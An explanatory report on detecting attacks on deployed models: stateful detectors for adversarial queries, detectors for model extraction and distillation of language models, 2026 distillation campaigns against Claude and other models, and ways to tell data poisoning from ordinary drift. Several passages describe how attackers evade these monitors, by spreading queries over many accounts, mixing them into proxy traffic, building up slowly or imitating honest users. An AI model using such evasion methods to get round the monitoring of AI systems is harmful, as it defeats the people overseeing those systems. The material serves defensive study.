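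The 0.1% false-alarm rate was measured on unrelated photographs. A customer with a security camera might send thousands of pictures of the same car park, which this detector could easily mistake for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses this by adding a second test. The software first collects runs of at least 15 similar images by comparing small patches of each image with patches from earlier ones, then checks how the model's confidence changes over the run.

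In an attack, each image depends on the model's answer to the last, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction, for example 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86. With an unchanging car park, it should vary at random around the same level. The software tests for this with the Ljung-Box statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of images in the run, and rₖ is the correlation between confidence scores that are k images apart. A large Q means earlier scores help predict later ones. The software flags the run if the p-value is below 0.025.

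Lee and colleagues compared their method with Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity. They mixed queries from five attacks with 7,000 honest images, 2,000 of which were stills from cameras. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10: honest queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries flagged | ImageNet: honest queries flagged |
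|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity plus confidence over time | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

(Lee and colleagues also define the false-positive rate as the proportion of flagged queries that were honest. That definition can't be the one behind these figures, because the detection and false-positive rates would then always add up to 100%.)

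Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, and the second test removed nearly all of them. A rate of 6% is still high, since it means 60,000 false alarms per million honest requests. However, most companies would receive a smaller proportion of near-identical pictures than this test contained.

The camera stills were also an easy case for the second test. Lee and colleagues shuffled them here, which would remove any trend in the model's confidence. They kept successive stills in order in a separate experiment and flagged none of 300 honest sequences, so the shuffling doesn't explain the whole result. But a fixed camera mostly records the same scene. They did not test photographs taken from a car approaching a traffic sign. Each photograph would show the sign more clearly, so the model's confidence would probably rise steadily, as it might in an attack.

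### Windows of language-model traffic

Queries that copy a language model don't have to resemble one another closely. An attacker can collect thousands of different questions, each of which an ordinary customer might have asked. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare whole windows of queries using MMD, the measure that compares similarity within and between two sets of inputs:

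1. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that questions about similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. Before monitoring begins, the software draws pairs of windows from past traffic that the company believes to be honest, and calculates the MMD² between the windows in each pair. It sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the pairs fall below.
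3. It compares each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 windows of past traffic, averages the 20 results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The company needs no examples of attacks to set this up.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attacker and normal query sets. The attackers' queries came from four published methods of copying language models and were medical questions, reading-comprehension questions or sentences derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included medical conversations with a chatbot, film reviews and news articles. For each pair, they tested windows that contained only normal queries, only attackers' queries, or a mixture.

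A window with only attackers' queries represents a single hostile user. The detector flagged all of these windows and only 0.3% of the normal ones. The false alarm rate was lower than the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold would suggest because the software sets the threshold using individual comparisons but applies it to an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less.

The mixed windows represent traffic from many users, or an attacker who hides among ordinary requests. The table shows the proportion of windows that the detector and five of the six alternatives each flagged. Liu and colleagues adapted all six alternatives to use the same windows and embeddings.

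| Method | Normal windows | 5% attack share | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis: how far queries lie from the centre of past ones | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT: pairs of similar queries | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE: how unusual each text is | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| CAP: how widely the queries are spread | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
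| PRADA: regular distances | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the attacks than MMD at a 5% share, but it would also raise far more false alarms. A million requests make about 667 windows of 1,500. If none contained an attack, MMD would raise about two false alarms and Mahalanobis distance about 95.

PRADA did even worse in a version closer to the original, flagging 51.6% of normal users' queries and 49.0% of attackers', about as well as flagging queries at random. Distances between text embeddings evidently behave differently from distances between images, so a detector's results on images are weak evidence of how it would perform on a language model.

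Larger windows made attacks in mixed traffic much easier to detect. On five of the pairs, with a 5% attack share, MMD detected 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. If the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the attack share, matching the 93.7% detection rate at a 10% share would take windows of about 150,000 queries at a 1% share. Liu and colleagues did not test shares below 5%.

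The result for single users is probably better than a provider would get in practice. The normal windows were random samples from a pool of queries, so they differed from past traffic only by chance. But a real hospital might ask only about medicine and a law firm only about contracts, so their windows would differ from the provider's total traffic even though neither is copying the model. A provider could instead compare each account with its own past queries, but new accounts have none, and attackers often use new accounts.

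The detector also depends on clean reference data. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of the reference queries with attackers' queries, the detection rate at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% of the reference data contaminated, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows, because normal traffic no longer matched the reference data.

### Attackers with many accounts

PRADA and the detector from Chen and colleagues examine each account separately, so an attacker can divide the queries among several. PRADA runs no test until an account has produced more than 100 distances. The smallest attack on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries, so an attacker could send 100 from each of 16 accounts without being tested. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could get around PRADA. Chen and colleagues accepted the same weakness in their detector but assumed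 that each account would require something like a valid credit card or phone number. At €1 per account, the 290 accounts needed for the Boundary Attack would cost €290. That would deter an attacker with little to gain, but not a thief who expected to take €9,000.

A company can instead search for similar queries across all of its customers. Blacklight compares each new image with everyone's earlier images, so spreading near-copies across several accounts doesn't hide them. But unrelated customers also often send similar images, such as photographs of the same landmark or product, which makes false alarms more likely.

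The model's operator can also group accounts that seem related because they share a payment card, an internet address or a daily timetable, and test each group as if it were one customer. If 100 accounts send 15 queries each, no account has enough history to test, but together they send 1,500, the window size that MMD flagged every time. The people who monitor a model's inputs may not have the payment records needed to group accounts by card.

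Attackers have defeated some published detectors by adapting their queries to them. But evading a detector can require more queries or make the copied model less accurate. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker using a single account would need at least three to ten decoy queries for each useful one to get past PRADA. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who copied a model that judges film reviews, using queries chosen to look more like normal traffic. At a 5% share, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 67.4%.

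If an attacker's queries follow exactly the same distribution as honest customers' queries, no test of their content can tell the two apart better than chance. The attacker still has to send enough queries to copy the model, so the company may notice the volume, but only if the attacker sends more than honest customers do.

The computer scientist Ari Karchmer proved a stronger result about detectors that examine the distribution of a customer's queries and run in a realistic amount of time. For models that a small decision tree can represent, no such detector can both let honest customers use the model freely and stop every attacker from copying it. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is extremely hard. The attacker's queries in the proof differ from honest ones, but finding the difference would require solving that problem. Real attackers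 may not disguise their queries this way, and the result doesn't cover other evidence, such as who paid for the accounts.

### What AI companies found in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described three campaigns to distil the company's language model, Claude. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese AI companies, which it said had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

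| Company | Exchanges | What the queries sought | What linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replacements for politically sensitive answers | Details attached to the requests, which Anthropic traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Details attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
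| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request details, servers, and timing that matched the company's published product plans |

The accounts sent an average of about 670 queries each. That is a lot for a casual user but not for a programmer who uses Claude every day, so a limit on total queries per account low enough to catch these accounts would also have caught many honest customers.

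The accounts were easier to recognise as a group than individually. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. More generally, Anthropic found large numbers of repetitive prompts that focused on a few abilities. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. A single request like this would not be unusual, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. IP addresses helped Anthropic identify who was responsible, as did tips from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

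These signals come mostly from query records, combined with account and payment information. Anthropic does not mention a drop in Claude's accuracy or a shift in its overall traffic. The campaigns therefore suggest that exploratory attacks leave a trace through repetition, but they give no reason to think that an ordinary drift check would have found it. Anthropic had built classifiers and other tools specifically to detect distillation and groups of accounts acting together. It does not say which signal it noticed first.

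Some of the campaigns were built to defeat per-account checks. The companies got access through proxy services, which use large networks of accounts to resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. Mixing lowers the share of attack queries within each account, as it did in the mixed windows that Liu and colleagues tested. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

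Other developers reported similar attacks. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign. A campaign of 100,000 requests would be less than 1% as large as the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

The dates that companies have published show that such campaigns can run for weeks or months:

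- Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.
- Anthropic later accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, or about six weeks, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic made the accusation public in late June.
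- On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. The earliest activity that OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, up to 13 weeks before the report.

The US government reported the longest period of copying. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the campaigns began by late 2024 at the latest and counted millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They said the campaigns used proxies and misused accounts, and noted that distillation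 is also a legitimate way to develop models. If late 2024 is right, the copying had gone on for more than a year before Anthropic publicly described the three campaigns against it, though Anthropic may have known about some of it earlier.

Outsiders can't check most of this because the companies hold the query records. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts it found to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Query records can be good evidence that accounts are acting together but weak evidence of who controls them.

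By October, Anthropic was reporting "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

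Much of that reduction seems to have come from withholding valuable data rather than from finding attackers in the query record. The journalist 许 explains in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning because its own tests had shown how valuable the reasoning was. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Anthropic also used classifiers with a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to block attempts to extract the reasoning, and tightened usage limits on accounts that kept trying. It closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began.

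The 90% to 99% figure is also based only on tokens taken by accounts that Anthropic has identified as distillers, so a campaign it never noticed would be missing from the totals both before and after the change.

Detecting distillation can also cost a company money, since the attackers pay for their queries. According to 许, Anthropic said that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A company that sells access to a model therefore has a financial reason not to look closely for distillation, a conflict of interest that the imaginary bank doesn't have over fraudulent payments.

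OpenAI said in November that it had closed thousands, and at times tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts in a week, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI tries to close a whole network of accounts at once, which makes it harder for the attacker to continue with the rest. The number of closures doesn't show how much copying OpenAI prevented, because a proxy service can open new accounts and continue.

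## Telling an attack from ordinary change

An alarm shows that a monitored measure has changed, but not why. Most alarms are not caused by attacks. Retraining the model is the usual remedy for ordinary change, but it can make a poisoning attack worse, so staff need to know the cause before they respond.

### One shift, several causes

Suppose the share of the imaginary bank's payments made at night rises from 10% to 12%. Customers may be shopping late before Christmas, or a large food-delivery company may have signed up. A supplier may have started recording times in a different time zone, so some evening payments now count as night payments. Or a gang may be using stolen cards while the owners sleep. A KS test on the hour of payment could give the same result in all four cases.

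Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. One of its inputs is how much each subscriber has listened recently. If people lose interest, this number falls and more of them cancel. The number also falls if the software fails to match subscribers with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, but this doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel. The service may need to retrain the model if people have lost interest, but it needs to repair the software if the matching has failed.

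They also measured what happens when a company assumes the wrong cause. They tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without current labels. The first assumes that customers have changed, and the second assumes that only the recording has. When customers had changed, the first estimate was off by 0.01 and the second by 0.41. When the matching had failed, the first was off by 0.16 and the second by 0.05. When both had happened, both estimates were less accurate than assuming that the score had stayed the same.

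Leest and colleagues did not study attacks. An attack is another possible cause of change, and an attacker who can choose the inputs may be able to make the attack look like one of the other causes.

### How many alarms are attacks

Suppose the bank tests 100 features every day at the 1% significance level. Even if nothing changes, it should expect 100 × 365 × 0.01 = 365 false alarms a year. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each test to 0.01%, which reduces the expected number to 3.65 a year.

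Ordinary changes also set off alarms. Suppose the bank's data shift harmlessly 20 times a year, the bank detects one attack a year, and each event causes one alarm.

| Alarms in a year | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 365 | About 4 |
| Harmless changes | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion that are attacks | 1 in 386 | About 1 in 25 |

If each alarm takes half a working day to investigate, the correction cuts the work from 193 days a year to about 12.

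The correction also lowers the tests' power. If the bank had an 80% chance of detecting a change on a given day, it now has a 32% chance and would need about 1.9 times as many inputs to get back to 80%. An attack that lasts five days still has about an 85% chance of setting off an alarm, if each day's test uses fresh data. The correction therefore mostly delays detection of long attacks, but it may cause the bank to miss short ones.

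Better statistics can't raise the share of alarms caused by attacks much further. Even with no chance alarms, only one alarm in 21 would be an attack, because the other 20 would come from real but harmless changes. Staff need another sign that is more common in attacks than in other alarms. If a follow-up check was positive for 80% of attacks and 10% of other alarms, about one positive result in four would be an attack.

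The number of drift alarms isn't a reliable sign of an attack. *Online AutoML* reports experiments on networked devices in which a drift detector raised 13 alarms for one classifier both when the training data were clean and when 40% of the training records had false labels. For another classifier, it raised none with clean data and 15 with poisoned data.

### Sudden changes and slow ones

In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, including the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use (announced in CISA's *AI Data Security*; full text in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The agencies call it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning, and suggest judging by speed. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack.

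But two of the guidance's own examples of drift can happen overnight. A data supplier could switch from miles to kilometres, which would raise every distance by 61%, or a merger could change which employees open which files. If 10 of the bank's 20 harmless changes and its one attack were sudden, only one in 11 sudden changes would be an attack.

The rule could also lead staff to mistake a slow attack for drift. The guidance recommends responding to drift by regularly updating the model with current data, which in this case would include the attacker's. It also advises organisations to look for anomalies and clean the data before every training run, which might remove some of the poisoned data.

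### A hidden second model

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, studied attackers who probe a model and then evade it. They list three features that set the resulting drift apart:

- Only malicious inputs change.
- The change depends on the deployed model, because the attacker designs inputs that this particular model will accept.
- The change makes the model less accurate, since the attack would otherwise be pointless.

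Staff need true labels to check whether only malicious inputs have changed or whether accuracy has fallen. But the attack's dependence on the model suggests a test that needs no labels, because inputs designed to fool one model may not fool another that the attacker couldn't probe. The detector that Sethi and Kantardzic built on this idea, Predict-Detect, works as follows:

1. The software ranks the features by how well each one separates malicious from legitimate inputs in the training data, then deals them alternately into two sets.
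2. It trains one model on each set. The first model answers customers, and the second model's answers stay secret.
3. For each new input, it checks whether the two models disagree, and updates a fading average of the disagreement rate.
4. If the average moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the software suspects an attack.
5. Staff then label the next few hundred inputs. If accuracy has fallen significantly, the software retrains both models on those inputs.

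At the bank, the first model might use the amount, hour and country, while the hidden model uses the type of shop and the time since the card's last purchase. A thief might learn by trial and error that €300 payments at lunchtime are safe, but no amount of probing would show that the hidden model flags three gift card purchases in ten minutes.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the detector on simulated attacks in streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began probing after 1,000 inputs and attacking after 10,000. For comparison, they also tested their earlier detector, MD3, which counts the inputs a model is unsure about. The table shows the model's accuracy over the whole stream.

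| Data | No response to the attack | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every label available at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 missed all four attacks because the attacker discarded any input that seemed likely to get a low-confidence prediction. Predict-Detect caught all four and needed labels for only 2.5% of the inputs.

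However, legitimate inputs never changed in these streams, so the experiment shows that Predict-Detect detects attacks, but not that it can tell them from other changes. If a broken feed recorded every shop as a supermarket, the bank's two models would probably disagree more often. If the fault also affected features that the first model used, accuracy could fall and the software would wrongly confirm an attack.

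The signal would also be much weaker at the bank, where frauds are a tiny part of the traffic. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 2% of payments, and all 200 of a gang's daily frauds cause disagreements. The rate would rise to about 2.02%. By the formula for drift checks, the bank would need about four million payments, or four days' traffic, to detect the rise.

Hiding features also lowers accuracy, because the model that answers customers can't use them. A classifier of phishing websites was 96.3% accurate with all its features, but the weaker of two models with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. For spam emails, the loss was only 0.3 points.

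### Separating poison from real change

Poisoning can also imitate concept drift. Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector meant to follow real changes and ignore poisoned records (*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, 2020). They assume that a real change becomes more common over time, while attacks come periodically and usually make up a small part of the data.

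The detector works in three steps:

1. A small neural network learns to compress recent records, including their labels, and reconstruct them.
2. For each new batch of 25 to 100 records, the software measures the average reconstruction error, which rises when the records are unlike those the network has learned.
3. It calculates the trend in these errors and tests whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the software raises an alarm.

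To keep poisoned data from influencing the network, one addition gives less weight to extreme records during training, and another switches off inputs that look like noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk poisoned six artificial and six real data streams, each containing between 1 million and 9.6 million records. They either gave random false labels to 5% to 25% of the records or inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial records, each block with a consistent but false pattern. They compared how well a decision tree performed when different detectors triggered its adaptation. The table shows average robustness scores over the 12 streams for their detector and two of the five detectors they compared it with.

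| Detector | Random false labels | Inserted blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Korycki and Krawczyk's | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| WSTD, the best of the rivals | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| EDDM | 0.57 | 0.39 |

(The paper's formula defines the score as the proportion of accuracy lost, so lower would be better, but its authors treat higher scores as better, which fits their account of the results. The scores are safer as a ranking than as exact measurements.)

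Their detector came first on every stream. Even 100 inserted blocks contain only 25,000 records, or at most 2.5% of a stream, but the blocks did more harm than the false labels because a consistent false pattern is harder to dismiss as noise.

These results measure how accurate the decision tree remained, not how often the detector identified the cause of a change. The detector never labels anything an attack. It is designed not to react to poisoned data, so when it works, security staff get no warning. It could also ignore a real change that starts small, such as the arrival of the first customers at a new kind of shop. The attacks were random or artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

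### Whether the signs survive a patient attacker

Each of these signs has other possible causes, and a patient attacker has some way to avoid each one.

| Sign of an attack | What else can cause it | How a patient attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The change is sudden | New units, a merger, a software update | Start small and grow slowly |
| Only malicious inputs change | Criminals adopt a new fraud without studying the model | Poison with purchases that cardholders confirm as genuine |
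| A hidden model disagrees | A fault in the features that one model uses | Imitate honest customers in every respect, even ones that seem irrelevant |
| Accuracy falls | Ordinary concept drift | Keep the number of attacks low |
| Odd records come in small bursts | A sale, or a new shop | Continue steadily, so that the records look like lasting change |

Speed is the weakest sign, because an attacker can avoid it by building up slowly, though this costs money. Suppose the gang starts with two frauds a day and adds two more each day until it reaches 200. Over those 100 days it commits 10,100 frauds, instead of the 20,000 it would have committed at 200 a day. At €500 each, it gives up nearly €5 million, and the bank receives disputes about the early frauds long before the gang reaches its full rate.

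Disagreement with a hidden model is the hardest sign for an attacker to avoid, because probing doesn't reveal the hidden features. But this protection can wear off if the bank blocks cards because of the hidden model, since the gang can then learn from which cards it loses. Sethi and Kantardzic found that reassigning the features between the models at each retraining made the models slightly more accurate, but they advise avoiding it where possible because it moves hidden features into the model that attackers can probe.

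More recent work suggests that evading a drift detector is possible but not always easy. Hinder and colleagues proved that some changes escape common detectors, but add that these changes may be numerically unstable, which could make them hard to produce in real traffic. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attackers could often evade both a malware classifier and the drift detector that chose files for staff to inspect, though larger changes or more poisoned data sometimes made the attack less successful.

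### Investigating an alarm

No single sign is reliable, so staff have to combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose the share of night payments at the bank has risen by 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 payments a day.

1. *Rule out a fault.* Leest and colleagues recommend keeping records of which tables and processing steps produced each feature. A time-zone error would affect every payment from one supplier, starting at the moment of a software update.
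2. *Find the inputs behind the alarm.* Staff compare shops, countries and card types to see where the increase is concentrated. Here, 2,800 of the 3,000 extra payments went to 14 small web shops.
3. *Trace them to accounts or data sources.* Staff check whether the shops registered in the same week or share a bank account. For training data, the May 2025 guidance recommends a signed log, which nobody can rewrite, of where each record came from and how it changed.
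4. *Label a sample.* Investigators ring the cardholders behind 60 of the extra payments. If none of the payments is fraudulent, the fraud rate among the extra payments is probably below 5%, with 95% confidence.
5. *Compare with an earlier model.* Staff run an older version of the classifier on the same payments.

When staff can label only a few inputs, they can find more attacks if the sample includes inputs on which the two models disagree. In one experiment by Sethi and Kantardzic, 5% of inputs were malicious and staff could label only 25 after an alarm. A random sample was 4% malicious, compared with 48% when the software took up to half of the sample from inputs on which the models disagreed. The retrained model's F1 score over the stream was 0.84 with that method and 0.66 with random sampling. At the bank, the gang's 200 frauds would make up about 1% of the payments on which the models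 disagreed, which is still low but 50 times their share of all payments.

However, labels can mislead. In the earlier backdoor example, a sample of the accomplices' €437.50 payments would contain no fraud. Only the links between the accounts or the repeated amount would look suspicious.

The older classifier helps to distinguish poisoning from evasion. The table assumes that staff have already labelled the payments.

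| Older classifier | Current classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the frauds | Misses them | Poisoned or badly labelled data in a recent retraining |
| Misses them | Misses them | Evasion, a new kind of fraud, or poisoning that began before the older version |
| Accepts honest payments | Declines them | Availability poisoning, or faulty labels |

If staff suspect poisoning, they can retrain the classifier without the suspicious records and see whether the errors disappear.

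### Why retraining should wait

Retraining the model automatically after every alarm skips investigating the cause. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can exploit this by injecting false data when the real data isn't changing, so that the model adapts to the false data. False data injected during a real change can slow or prevent the model's adaptation to that change. False alarms also take up experts' time, even when the experts correctly recognise the data as hostile.

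Automatic retraining is especially risky when it uses only recent data. Suppose the online marketplace labels 1,000 listings a day and normally trains on a full year of them. A gang gets false labels onto 100 of each day's listings for five days. Those 500 poisoned records are about 0.14% of a year's data, but if an alarm triggers retraining on only those five days, they make up 10% of the training data.

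After an evasion attack, the model needs correctly labelled examples of the attack, so refusing to retrain isn't a solution either. Predict-Detect recovered its accuracy by retraining on such examples. Even then, the attacker might influence which inputs staff label or what the model learns from them, and Sethi and Kantardzic left both problems to later research.

A safer rule is for an alarm to start an investigation and put the new training records on hold. Staff can then release the records they trust, retrain the model, and test it on cases the attacker couldn't have influenced. The gang keeps stealing in the meantime, but the bank can limit the loss without retraining, for example with a temporary rule that has an investigator review all payments to the 14 web shops.
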